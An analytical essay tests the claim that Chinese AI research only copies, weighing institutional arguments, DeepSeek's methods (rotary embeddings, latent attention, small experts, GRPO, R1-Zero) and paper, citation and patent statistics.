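# The Belief That Chinese AI Research Only Copies

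## Where the belief came from and the case for it

People who believe that Chinese AI research only copies think that companies and universities in China reproduce methods that others, mostly Americans, discovered, and add little of their own. In the early 2010s, Western business writers said the same about Chinese technology as a whole, and commentators later applied the claim to AI. Gordon (2025), in *How DeepSeek erased Silicon Valley's AI lead*, gives the slogan as "The U.S. innovates, China iterates", with a less flattering version in which China imitates. Many people dropped the belief in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model about as good as one that OpenAI, the American maker of ChatGPT, had released a few months earlier.

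Most of the dispute concerns large language models, which are neural networks that developers train on large amounts of text to predict and produce text. Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it does. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published those numbers, so others can run and modify it. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, and American companies have accused Chinese rivals of distilling their models. A fast follower is a developer that reproduces others' advances soon after they appear.

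### Three claims in one phrase

"China only copies" runs together three claims, and people often offer evidence for one as if it settled another.

"China copies" is a claim about where ideas come from, namely that Chinese labs mostly reproduce work that someone else did first. A method that a Chinese lab published first and that developers elsewhere then adopted is evidence against it. One such method is enough to disprove that Chinese labs only copy, but disproving that they mostly copy takes a steady series of them.

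"China is behind" means that the best Chinese model is weaker than the best model anywhere. The claim would be false if a Chinese model matched the leader on tests its own developer did not choose. Since that can change within months, the claim needs a date.

"China cannot innovate" is the most sweeping of the three. Its holders think that political control, schooling and law in China prevent original work, however much money the state spends. They allow for exceptions, so a single invention is weak evidence against the claim. Refuting it would take sustained original work by people who trained and worked in China while those institutions stayed as they are, because the claim would survive if they loosened first.

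Trailing the frontier is poor evidence that a lab only copies, because a lab that is short of chips can invent a great deal and still trail, and a fast follower can catch up using only borrowed ideas. Neither trailing nor copying shows that a lab is unable to invent.

### The institutional argument

*Why China can't innovate* (Abrami, Kirby and McFarlan, 2014), published in the *Harvard Business Review*, is the best-known statement of the claim that China cannot innovate, but its title is blunter than its content. Its subtitle is "and what it's doing about it". The article opens with gunpowder, the compass and paper money, and attributes to "many" the view that China is a land of "rule-bound rote learners". Abrami, Kirby and McFarlan's own complaint, quoted in Brookings' *The Ties that Bind*, was that the governance of state-owned universities leaves "too many decisions to too few, too self-important,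 people", a fault a government could fix.

The Brookings commentary is more concrete about how party control might stop an idea. Each university department has a Communist Party representative with an office beside the chair's, and party members hold 30 to 40 percent of the board seats in engineering societies. The writer watched party members end a rambling discussion by remarking that the Party would not be interested. The writer concedes that the idea was impractical, but says Western societies tolerate such talk because some of it leads to something useful. This is one observer's anecdote, but it gives the argument a mechanism, which is that most original ideas look like a waste of time at first and a board that must follow a party line will drop them early.

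Gupta and Wang, in *China Can't be A Global Innovation Leader*, put numbers to the case. In 2012 China accounted for about 14 percent of the world's research spending, but for less than 2 percent of the patents that any leading office outside China granted. Half of the patents that did originate in China went to subsidiaries of multinationals. Inventors in Japan received 20 percent of American patents that year and inventors in China 1.8 percent. Gupta and Wang blamed several things for the gap:

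- State-owned firms dominate the economy, face little competition and exist mainly to provide jobs.
- Research grants follow connections. They quote two deans of life sciences, at Tsinghua and Peking universities, who complained in *Science* that good research counted for less than "schmoozing with powerful bureaucrats and their favorite experts".
- Schools reward memorisation over creative problem solving.
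- Weak protection of intellectual property may help to bring foreign technology in, but it gives the best Chinese inventors little reason to invent.

Vivek Wadhwa, who had led a research team at Duke University, made a sharper version of the argument for a debate in *The Economist*. In *Chinese Can Innovate–But China Can't*, Wadhwa (2013) wrote that Chinese immigrants had founded 12 percent of Silicon Valley's start-ups and contributed to 17 percent of America's global patents. The students he taught at Tsinghua seemed to him no different from those at Stanford or Berkeley. If Chinese people do original work after emigrating, he argued, the obstacle must be the system they left. He wrote that founders in China don't share their ideas because they fear that larger firms or the government will take them, and that copying something that works is safer than risking failure.

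The comparison with emigrants is the best evidence in this literature, but emigrants are not a random sample, since more adventurous people are probably more likely to leave. Many of the emigrant founders and inventors had also attended Chinese schools first, which makes rote learning look like a weak explanation. Wadhwa reaches the same conclusion as Gupta and Wang, but his reasons and theirs partly undermine each other.

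All of them left room for exceptions. Gupta and Wang named the telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE. Wadhwa named the electronics firm Xiaomi and granted that Chinese companies were very good at incremental improvement, but still ended by predicting that China would never fulfil its potential as an innovator while its government remained involved. The government has remained involved, so later events can test that prediction.

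In a May 2024 article in *Foreign Affairs*, the China scholar George Magnus wrote that China could not create a climate of innovation while its politics stayed rigid. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, uses this article as its example of the belief in *The World's Innovation Fire-Breathing Dragon*. ITIF replies that people once assumed the same about South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore, and were wrong.

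The analogy works well against the argument from schooling and deference to authority, since critics had made the same complaint about those countries. It works less well against the argument from party control. South Korea and Taiwan became democracies around 1990, so a defender of the belief can answer that they gave up the controls that China has kept. That answer is harder to make about Singapore.

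ITIF also defines "invention" as coming up with an idea that is new to the world, which it thinks the United States is quite good at, and "innovation" as turning inventions into useful products and selling them globally. China plainly innovates by that definition. But the complaint about AI research was always about invention, and ITIF's reply does little to answer it.

### From technology in general to AI

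Gupta and Wang had borrowed the phrase "iterative innovation" from Kai-Fu Lee, a computer scientist and venture capitalist who once ran Google's business in China. Lee used it for the habit of taking an existing idea and adjusting it for the Chinese market. In his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*, he used much the same observation to predict Chinese success.

Lee argued that AI was leaving an "Age of Discovery", in which brilliant researchers hold the advantage, and entering an "Age of Implementation", according to a review in Fortune (2018). Barrett (2018), in *Ex-Google Exec Kai-Fu Lee Says China Is Winning the Race*, quotes him as saying that the race was now over "who can implement faster and better not who can invent better". Lee told an audience in Shanghai that the United States led fundamental research by at least ten years, according to Xing (2018) in *A tale of two tech giants*. But he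 thought this lead was worth little because academic researchers publish openly, and he predicted in the book that China would be slightly ahead in AI within five years.

Lee conceded most of the claim that China copies and argued only that copying would not matter, though many readers took his forecast as a warning about Chinese strength. He assumed that the big discoveries were over, or at least that the next ones would spread too fast to help whoever made them.

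The next Chinese announcement to draw wide attention seemed to be evidence against the belief. In June 2021, The Star (2021) reported that the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government-funded institute, had unveiled the world's most sophisticated language model, WuDao 2.0, surpassing those of Google and OpenAI. Headlines cited its 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3, a comparison that Tsinghua University repeated. But the two counts are not equivalent, because GPT-3 uses all of its parameters on every word, while WuDao 2.0 used only a fraction of its own at a time, and models of that type can need many times more parameters for the same ability. The institute also released few details of how it had trained the model. When OpenAI released ChatGPT eighteen months later, WuDao had no comparable product.

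Baidu, China's largest search company, presented Ernie Bot, its answer to ChatGPT, on March 16, 2023. Its chief executive, Robin Li, played recorded demonstrations where the audience had expected live ones. The shares fell 10 percent before closing 6.4 percent down, according to The Standard's *Baidu unveils ChatGPT rival Ernie*. The tests that journalists ran are better evidence than the share price, which reflected investors' disappointment and, Semafor soon reported, rebounded. Reuters' *China's Baidu reveals more capabilities of AI-powered chatbot Ernie* found that the bot's Chinese was good, but that it made factual errors and refused to discuss politics. The Chinese journalist Lin Zhijia (2023) was harsher, writing in *"Chinese-Style" OpenAI's "Crazy" 200 Days* that the country's models were all alike and had got no further than launch events. Gordon notes that the models that followed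 ChatGPT generally did worse than ChatGPT, even in Chinese.

Lee's five-year forecast also came due in 2023. Judging by these launches, "China is behind" was true at that date, and discovery had mattered after all. The launches gave some support to "China copies", since Baidu and its rivals were openly trying to match a product that OpenAI had made first. But they could not show that Chinese institutions were the cause, because ChatGPT had also caught Google unprepared, and Google had no Communist Party representative.

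### The criticism inside China

Chinese engineers and investors had their own version of the belief, that Americans go "from 0 to 1" and Chinese companies go "from 1 to 10". Its best-known critic is Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, who gave a long interview to an offshoot of the Chinese business outlet 36Kr in July 2024. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* is a full translation of the interview.

Liang agreed with the description. Silicon Valley had noticed DeepSeek's V2 model, Liang said, because a Chinese company had appeared as a contributor, when "most Chinese companies are used to following, not innovating". The interviewer observed that most of them copied the architecture of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, and Liang thought this reasonable for a firm that only wanted to build applications. Liang also distinguished being behind from copying more carefully than most Western commentators did.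 People speak of a gap of one or two years, Liang said, but "the real gap is the difference between originality and imitation". Liang estimated the lag too, saying that the best Chinese developers needed about four times the computing power, twice as much because of weaker model design and training, and twice again because they used data less efficiently.

Liang disagreed with the institutional argument about causes. In ChinaTalk's translation, Liang says that China has enough capital but lacks confidence and the knowledge of how to organise talented people. In Liang's view, companies had learned during thirty years of easy profits to wait for others to invent, and the habit would fade as those profits did. Nobody on the V2 team had returned from abroad. Most members were recent graduates of leading Chinese universities, the institutions that Abrami and colleagues had faulted.

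Liang had an interest in making some of these remarks, since a founder who is hiring gains from calling competitors followers. A Chinese businessman talking to a Chinese outlet is also unlikely to blame the Communist Party for anything, so Liang's silence about party control is weak evidence that it does no harm. The remarks about following are still better evidence, because they described Liang's own industry to readers who worked in it.

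People still used this vocabulary after DeepSeek's later success. In an interview translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the neuroscientist Mu-ming Poo classed the company's R1 model as development "from 1 to 100", not a breakthrough "from 0 to 1". Poo added that this kind of development may have the greater impact, which is close to what Lee had argued in 2018.

### A counterexample from 2021

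Three years before Liang's interview, six researchers at Zhuiyi Technology, a company in Shenzhen, published *RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021). The paper introduced rotary position embedding, a method that many of the world's leading models came to use.

The method solves a problem in the transformer, the network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that underlies nearly all language models. A transformer relates words to one another through "attention". It computes a list of numbers called a query for one word and a list called a key for another. The dot product of the two lists (the sum of their entry-by-entry products) determines how much the first word draws on the second. This calculation doesn't depend on word order, so without some extra signal a transformer treats "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" the same. Earlier designs mostly added position information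 to the numbers representing each word or to the attention score.

Su and colleagues rotated the numbers instead. A query and a key with two entries each can be drawn as arrows on a plane. The method turns the query of the word at position $m$ through an angle $m\theta$, and the key of the word at position $n$ through $n\theta$. Their dot product depends only on the lengths of the arrows and the angle between them. Rotation keeps the lengths the same and changes the angle by $(m-n)\theta$, so the words' positions affect the result only through the distance between them. For example, words at positions 3 and 5 differ by a turn of $2\theta$, as do words at positions 103 and 105.

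Real queries and keys have many more entries. For a length $d$, the method splits the entries into $d/2$ pairs and turns each pair at its own speed, $\theta_i = 10000^{-2(i-1)/d}$, so that the first pair turns by a full radian per word and the last hardly moves. With $R_m$ for the whole set of rotations at position $m$, the property is

$$(R_m q)^\top (R_n k) = q^\top R_{n-m}\, k.$$

In April 2021 Stella Biderman, Sid Black and colleagues at EleutherAI, an open research group, credited rotary position embedding to Jianlin Su's blog posts. They noted that it was already popular among some Chinese researchers and set out to publicize it more widely. In their tests on models with about 1.4 billion parameters, training converged roughly 30 percent faster than with learned positions, the kind GPT-3 used, and 10 to 20 percent faster than with a rival method from Google. The group then used it in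 its own model, described in *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022). *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) lists Google's PaLM among the adopters. Meta's paper *LLaMA* (2023) also cites Su for the method, so the Chinese companies that copied Llama's architecture were copying an idea that came partly from Shenzhen. The method appears again in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), and *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2026) calls it a core component of modern transformers.

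"Only copies" was false well before anyone in the West had heard of DeepSeek, and the method Su and colleagues published is enough to show it. The method doesn't refute "China is behind", since publishing it helped the leaders as much as anyone. It is modest evidence against "China cannot innovate", because Su and colleagues improved one part of a design that came from Google, starting from the sine and cosine functions in the original transformer paper. They also worked at a company, outside the state universities and state-owned firms that the institutional argument is mainly about. But weak protection of intellectual property could hardly have discouraged Su, who explained the method on a blog for anyone to use.

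## What DeepSeek's methods added

Rotary position embedding was a single method, whereas DeepSeek's work is the best-known candidate for a steady series of original Chinese methods. Three of its methods matter most here: a compact memory for what a model has already read, a design that uses a small part of the model at a time, and a way to train by trial and error that takes less computation. DeepSeek published all three in the first half of 2024, before most Western readers knew the company's name.

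### Multi-head latent attention

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each new token, it compares a list of numbers called a query with similar lists, called keys, for all earlier tokens. It uses the results to take a weighted average of other lists, called values, which carry the content. Recomputing every key and value at each step would be slow, so the software stores them in memory in the KV cache. Each layer of the network runs many of these comparisons, called heads, in parallel. In an ordinary transformer, every head has its own keys and values, so the cache gets very large in a long conversation.

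Google researchers had already shrunk the cache by having attention heads share keys and values. Multi-query attention (2019) uses one set for all the heads in a layer, and grouped-query attention (2023) uses one set for each group of heads. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers, acknowledges both methods as inspiration.

DeepSeek lets the heads differ but stores only a summary from which the model can rebuild their keys and values. Let $h_t$ be the list of numbers that represents token $t$ in some layer. In the notation of the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024),

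$$c_t^{KV} = W^{DKV} h_t, \qquad k_t^C = W^{UK} c_t^{KV}, \qquad v_t^C = W^{UV} c_t^{KV}.$$

The matrix $W^{DKV}$ compresses $h_t$ into a much shorter list $c_t^{KV}$, which goes into the cache. The other two matrices expand that list into keys and values for every head. Training adjusts all three matrices together, so the model learns which information to keep.

Software can normally avoid the rebuilding step by merging $W^{UK}$ into the matrix that makes the queries. Rotary position embedding, the method from Shenzhen, prevents this merge because its rotation differs at every position. DeepSeek therefore stores an additional short key, $k_t^R = \text{RoPE}(W^{KR} h_t)$, which carries the position and is shared by all the heads.

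V3 needs about 70 KB of cache per token, according to Zhao and colleagues, or 576 numbers in each of its 61 layers. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B needs 327 KB and Meta's LLaMA-3.1 405B needs 516 KB. A text of 128,000 tokens, the length of a novel, therefore needs about 9 GB with V3, 42 GB with Qwen and 66 GB with LLaMA. But the models also have different numbers of layers and heads, so the sevenfold gap between V3 and LLaMA doesn't measure the effect of the method alone.

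*Low-Rank Key Value Attention* (O'Neill, Clancy and colleagues, 2026) reports a fairer test, in which researchers in Dublin at the software company Intercom trained models of equal size with different kinds of attention. The table gives each model's prediction error on text it had not seen, where lower is better. The percentages are cache sizes relative to ordinary attention.

| Parameters | Ordinary | Grouped-query | Multi-query | DeepSeek's latent attention |
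| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 128 million | 2.903 | 2.918 (50%) | 2.929 (17%) | 2.901 (8.3%) |
| 1.2 billion | 2.530 | 2.536 (33%) | 2.573 (8%) | 2.564 (8.3%) |
| 2.5 billion | 2.389 | 2.397 (33%) | 2.408 (6%) | 2.392 (8.3%) |
| 6.3 billion | 2.319 | 2.354 (6%) | 2.304 (3%) | 2.377 (12.5%) |

DeepSeek's method does save memory, and at two of the four model sizes it did so with almost no loss of quality. At 6.3 billion parameters, though, it came last, behind a 2019 Google method that used a quarter of the memory. O'Neill and colleagues were promoting their own rival method, and their largest model is about a hundredth the size of V3, so this is weak evidence about how DeepSeek's method performs at full scale.

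### Smaller experts

Between attention steps, a transformer passes every token through an ordinary neural network. A mixture of experts replaces that network with several, called experts, and adds a router that sends each token to a few of them. The model can then have many parameters while using only some of them on each token.

DeepSeek did not invent the mixture-of-experts design. The general idea goes back to a 1991 paper by Robert Jacobs and colleagues, and Google was building mixture-of-experts transformers by 2021 (Li, 2026, *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*). The French company Mistral released Mixtral, an open-weight model with eight large experts per layer, a month before DeepSeek published its own version.

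Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024) argued in *DeepSeekMoE* that using a few large experts wastes capacity, because each has to handle unrelated subjects and several end up learning the same common knowledge. Their main remedy was to split each expert into smaller ones. With 16 experts and two per token, a router can choose from $\binom{16}{2} = 120$ combinations. Splitting each expert into four and picking eight of the resulting 64 keeps the computation the same but raises the number of combinations to $\binom{64}{8} = 4{,}426{,}165{,}368$.

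Having more possible combinations of experts doesn't guarantee a better model, so test results are better evidence than the number of combinations. In DeepSeek's own tests, its model with 2 billion parameters matched a model that used an older Google design and had 1.5 times the expert parameters and computation.

Dai and colleagues also set aside some shared experts, which process every token and can hold common knowledge. They credit the prototype to other researchers' work from 2022 and claim only that they came to it for a different reason. Shared experts may also matter less than splitting experts into smaller ones, since Li notes that Alibaba built a large Qwen3 model with 128 small experts and no shared one.

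The third change is a different way to balance work among the experts. Left alone, a router tends to favour a few experts, and the others learn little. Developers usually added a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse at its real task. V3 instead adds a bias to each expert's score. After each training step, the bias is lowered a little if the expert was overloaded and raised a little if it was underused. Suppose two experts score 0.62 and 0.60 for a token, and the first has a bias of −0.03 while the second has none. The router picks the second, because 0.60 is higher than 0.59. The bias affects only the choice, and the original score still determines how much the expert's output counts. DeepSeek also kept a very small penalty as a safeguard.

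V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them, or 5.5 percent, on each token. Zhao and colleagues put its training computation at about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for LLaMA-3.1 405B, which uses all of its parameters on each token.

### GRPO

In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The usual algorithm for language models was PPO (proximal policy optimization), which OpenAI published in 2017. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the score an answer will get, and makes answers that score above the prediction more likely. The critic is usually about as large as the model. Predicting the score is also hard, because the critic must do it from an unfinished answer, and often only the finished answer is scored.

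*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which drops the critic. The model answers the same question several times, and the average score of the group takes the place of the critic's prediction. For $G$ answers with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose only the first of four answers is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25 and the population standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. The right answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Software that uses the sample standard deviation gives 1.5 and −0.5 instead. *OR Else* (2026) points out this sensitivity, among others.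 If all four answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the saving as holding two sets of model weights in memory instead of three. The saving is mostly practical. In DeepSeek's own comparison, PPO with default settings did much worse than GRPO on a mathematics test, but carefully tuned PPO came close. Comparing each answer with others to the same question was not new, as researchers had published a version of this technique in 2019.

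GRPO has faults, and the best-known account of them comes from Singapore. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified two biases:

- GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its length. A wrong answer of 1,000 tokens therefore gets a tenth of the penalty per token that a wrong answer of 100 tokens gets, and the model learns to ramble when it is wrong.
- Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. With eight answers, one right answer means dividing by 0.33, while an even split means dividing by 0.5.

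Their fix, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), removes both divisions, so the advantages in the example become 0.75 and −0.25. In fairness to DeepSeek, the same researchers found this length bias in popular PPO software that predates GRPO. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends Dr. GRPO to anyone whose model writes longer answers without getting more of them right.

DAPO, a variant from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives every token equal weight and discards groups in which the answers are all right or all wrong. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) proves that with right-or-wrong rewards, the standard deviation of a group's rewards is the size of the learning signal. GRPO divides by this number, Dr. GRPO does not, and DAPO discards the groups where it is zero.

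Researchers haven't settled on a best version. In *Part I*, an Alibaba-led team (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) got better results than GRPO or DAPO by keeping the group's mean but taking the standard deviation over the whole batch of questions, and by weighting every token equally. They tested only mathematics, on models of 4 and 8 billion parameters.

### R1-Zero and o1

In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first widely used reasoning model. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning but did not publish the details. DeepSeek published its own method four months later in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

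R1-Zero is the more interesting of the paper's two models. Developers normally show a model worked solutions before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek skipped that stage and applied GRPO directly to V3's base model, sampling 16 answers per question. It rewarded the model for a correct final answer and for marking off its reasoning from its answer, but did not score the reasoning itself. On AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, the model's score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, or 86.7 percent when it took a majority vote over several attempts. These figures come from a later revision of the paper. The answers also grew longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common.

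R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. To train R1, the model released as a product, DeepSeek put back a few thousand worked examples and added further rounds of training. R1 scored slightly higher than o1 on AIME (79.8 percent to 79.2), but lower on graduate-level science questions (71.5 to 75.7) and on a test of obscure facts (30.1 to 47.0). DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports.

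R1-Zero is good evidence that checking final answers is enough to draw long, careful reasoning out of a strong base model, but not that reinforcement learning created the reasoning from nothing. When the Singapore group gave V3's base model 500 mathematics problems, the model already wrote "wait" and "Aha!" before any reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues suspect that GRPO's length bias explains part of the growth in answer length, which DeepSeek had attributed to the model learning to think for longer. DeepSeek notes that the base model's web data contained a lot of reasoning, some of it written by OpenAI's models.

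OpenAI built a reasoning model, o1, before DeepSeek did, and knowing that something works is a large part of discovering how. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, had also published work on reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers in November 2024, using smaller models. But OpenAI hadn't published a paper explaining how to build o1, so DeepSeek had to work out much of the method for itself.

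### The $5.576 million figure

The V3 report contains the cost figure that made DeepSeek famous. The calculation is short:

| Stage | GPU hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Later fine-tuning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The chips were H800s, which Nvidia designed to comply with US export controls, the government's limits on selling advanced chips to China. The $2 is an assumed rental price, although DeepSeek says it trained on its own cluster of 2,048 H800s. DeepSeek states that the total excludes earlier research and trial experiments on designs, algorithms and data. That figure is hours multiplied by a price, so it also leaves out salaries and the cost of buying the cluster. The table omits the cost of training an early R1 model, from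 which V3 learned some of its reasoning.

The $5.576 million covers only V3's final training run. It can fairly be compared with the cost of another model's final run, but comparing it with a company's budget is misleading. The same is true of the $294,000 that DeepSeek gives for R1, which covers only the extra training on top of V3.

### Use outside China

Developers outside China adopted these methods, which suggests they were more than local variations on American work. GRPO spread fastest. The Allen Institute switched from PPO to GRPO for its Tülu models in February 2025, and Mistral trained its first reasoning model, Magistral, with a modified GRPO that June. Mistral had released its own mixture-of-experts model, Mixtral, just before DeepSeek's first, but Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, closely follows the design of DeepSeek's V3, including latent attention, small experts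 and a shared expert.

Whether OpenAI borrowed from DeepSeek is less clear. Its open-weight gpt-oss-120b has 128 experts per layer and uses four per token, which is closer to DeepSeek's approach than to Mixtral's eight experts per layer. But the resemblance doesn't prove borrowing, and the largest American labs publish too little about their main models for outsiders to tell what methods they use.

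### Efficiency inside an American paradigm

A defender of the belief can accept all of this and still object that DeepSeek only made existing methods more efficient. An efficiency innovation reaches a known level of ability with less computing, memory or money, whereas a new paradigm, such as the transformer or the reasoning model, produces abilities that earlier methods did not. Latent attention reduces memory use, small experts reduce computation, and GRPO removes the need for a separate critic model. DeepSeek describes V3's architecture as "still within the Transformer" framework. Mu-ming Poo made the same point in describing R1 as development "from 1 to 100".

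The objection that DeepSeek only improved efficiency, without introducing a new paradigm, is mostly accurate, but it doesn't show that China only copies, because a new way to save memory is still new. Most American research doesn't introduce a new paradigm either. Grouped-query attention and Google's work on mixtures of experts were also efficiency innovations, and few people conclude that Google only copies. The objection better supports the claim that China cannot innovate, since someone who holds that view could say that Chinese institutions allow improvements but prevent breakthroughs. However, new paradigms are so rare anywhere that their absence from one company's papers over about two years is weak evidence for this.

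The two categories are also less distinct than the objection requires. Reasoning models write very long answers, so the memory used per token partly determines how much reasoning is practical. V3's cache takes 70 KB per token, so a million tokens would take 70 GB for a single user.

DeepSeek's later papers mostly address that problem. In 2025 it introduced sparse attention, in which each new token attends to only a selection of the earlier ones. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces the latent attention used in V3, which shrinks the record of each token, with a method that merges the records of neighbouring tokens. Some of its layers merge small blocks and attend only to the most relevant of them, while others merge much larger blocks and attend to them all. At a million tokens, V4's larger version needs a tenth of the cache of its predecessor, V3.2, and 27 percent of the computation per token. V4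 also has a new way of carrying signals between layers, which builds on an earlier design that became unstable in deep networks. DeepSeek fixed this by constraining the matrix that mixes the signals so that every row and column sums to one, which stops the signals from growing as they pass through.

V4 keeps DeepSeek's small experts and GRPO, and borrows freely from others. It uses a Chinese refinement of Muon, a training algorithm from Keller Jordan and colleagues in the United States. DeepSeek also cites OpenAI's gpt-oss for a trick that lets attention heads ignore the text. The company was still inventing methods of its own, but it estimates in the paper that V4 trails the best models by about three to six months.

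## What paper counts and distillation show

DeepSeek is one company, so a defender of the belief can call it an exception. People judging Chinese AI research as a whole usually cite paper and patent counts, which seem to favour China, or reports that Chinese developers train their models on the output of American ones (distillation), which seem to support the belief. The counts mostly measure how much Chinese researchers produce and how much others notice it, and distillation concerns where some of the training data came from, so neither quite shows who has new ideas.

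### Papers and citations

Most of the counts come from the AI Index, an annual survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the latest edition, gives these figures:

| Measure | China | United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI papers, 2024 | 17.8% | 7.3% |
| Citations of AI papers, 2024 | 20.6% | 12.6% |
| Papers among the 100 most cited, 2024 | 41 | 46 |
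| AI patents granted, 2024 | 74.2% | 12.1% |
| Citations of AI patents, 2010–24 | 29.8% | 51.9% |
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 30 | 50 |

The shares of papers look low because Stanford HAI could not assign 39 percent of the 2024 papers to any country. If those papers split the same way as the rest, China's share would be about 29 percent and America's about 12 percent. The missing country records also make editions hard to compare. The Next Web (2026) put China's share at 23.2 percent, which is the previous edition's figure, and a reader who compared it with the newer figure might conclude that Chinese research had shrunk.

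The number of papers a country publishes is poor evidence about copying, because a paper that repeats someone else's work counts as much as *RoFormer*. The 100 most-cited papers are a better sample. Researchers in the United States contributed to 64 of them in 2021 and researchers in China to 33, and by 2024 the figures were 46 and 41. (A paper with authors in both countries counts for both.) These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that Chinese researchers only copy, because people seldom cite a copy when they could cite the original. But a much-cited paper may be a survey or a useful dataset that contains no new method.

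Hung (2025), in *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025*, found that the average Chinese AI paper has drawn more citations than the average American one since about 2019. Hung put the 2025 averages at roughly 38 citations for Chinese papers and 15 for American ones. Among the eleven countries and the European Union that Hung compared, China had about 38 percent of all papers and 48 percent of "high-impact" papers, meaning the most-cited quarter after adjusting for age. Hung warns that none of this proves higher quality, because citations also depend on the size of a research community, its language and its citing habits.

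An average of 38 is also hard to believe if it describes papers published in 2025, which had only months to collect citations. Stanford HAI, by contrast, found that American papers drew a share of citations 1.7 times their share of papers, and Chinese papers 1.2 times, so the average American paper got about 40% more citations than the average Chinese one. Both use OpenAlex data, but Hung defines AI more narrowly and divides the credit for joint papers, while Stanford HAI gives each country full credit. Other researchers plainly make heavy use of Chinese work, but which country leads in citations per paper seems to depend on how one counts.

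Paper counts are also becoming a worse measure of AI research. Companies made 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, but companies working alone wrote only 6 of the 100 most-cited papers of 2024, down from 19 two years earlier. The leading American labs now publish little about their best models, so these counts probably understate American research more than Chinese research.

The count of notable models avoids that problem, but it can include strong models with no new ideas in them. The research group Epoch AI picks the models by hand for advancing the state of the art, for historical significance or for citations. The list also changes. Stanford HAI's web page for the same chapter gives 59 American models and 35 Chinese ones, though the ratio is almost the same.

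### Patents

China's 74.2 percent share of AI patents is the most lopsided figure in the table and probably the weakest evidence. It includes patents granted by China's own patent office. Gupta and Wang excluded those from their figures for 2012 by counting only patents from leading offices abroad. Stanford HAI estimates that 44 percent of Chinese AI patents have not been cited by a later patent after ten years, compared with 19 percent of American ones.

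*AI Patents in the United States and China*, by Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026), asks a more useful question, which is how much each country's inventors draw on the other's work. Raw citation counts mislead here, because a country with more patents offers more to cite. For the Chinese patents of a given year, Fang and colleagues therefore calculate

$$p = \frac{n_{US}/x_{US}}{n_{CN}/x_{CN}},$$

where $n_{US}$ and $n_{CN}$ are the numbers of citations to American and Chinese patents, and $x_{US}$ and $x_{CN}$ are the numbers of earlier patents available to cite. A value of 1 means that Chinese inventors cite American patents as readily as Chinese ones. Suppose they make 300 citations to a stock of 1,000 American patents and 800 to a stock of 4,000 Chinese ones. The raw count favours the Chinese patents, but $p = 0.3/0.2 = 1.5$, so the inventors lean towards the American ones.

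Fang and colleagues found that Chinese patents rely on American patents more in AI than in other fields, while American patents rely on Chinese ones less in AI than in other fields. The imbalance is largest in algorithms and data, and smaller in hardware. Stanford HAI describes nearly the opposite pattern, in which American filings often cite Chinese patents and Chinese filings cite American ones far less. Stanford HAI did not adjust for the number of patents available, which probably explains at least part of the disagreement.

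The adjusted measure suits this purpose better, and it suggests that up to 2023, when the data end, AI ideas flowed mainly from the United States to China. That supports a mild version of the claim that China copies. It doesn't support the strong version, that Chinese research only copies, because a patent office is supposed to grant a patent only for something new compared with earlier work.

Two other results in the same paper bear on the institutional argument. Fang and colleagues estimated from share prices around the grant date that listed Chinese companies' AI patents were worth more than their other patents. Critics say that subsidies produce worthless patents, but investors would have little reason to value those. Private Chinese firms were also slightly more likely to cite patents from state-owned firms and research institutions than from other private firms (0.533 to 0.467). This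 suggests that the state sector produces some useful work, though a useful patent can still be a small improvement.

### A Chinese institute's own ranking

In July 2026 the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China, a state body, published an AI innovation index that it compiles with Peking University. *Global AI Innovation Index Report 2026 Released* (Liu Yin, 2026) lists scores of 78.44 for the United States and 60.49 for China, with every other country at least 20 points behind China. The American lead fell from 22.02 points for 2023 to 17.95 for 2025. The index covers 46 countries and combines 41 indicators, many of which concern industry, investment and computing power, so the total is a weak measure of originality.

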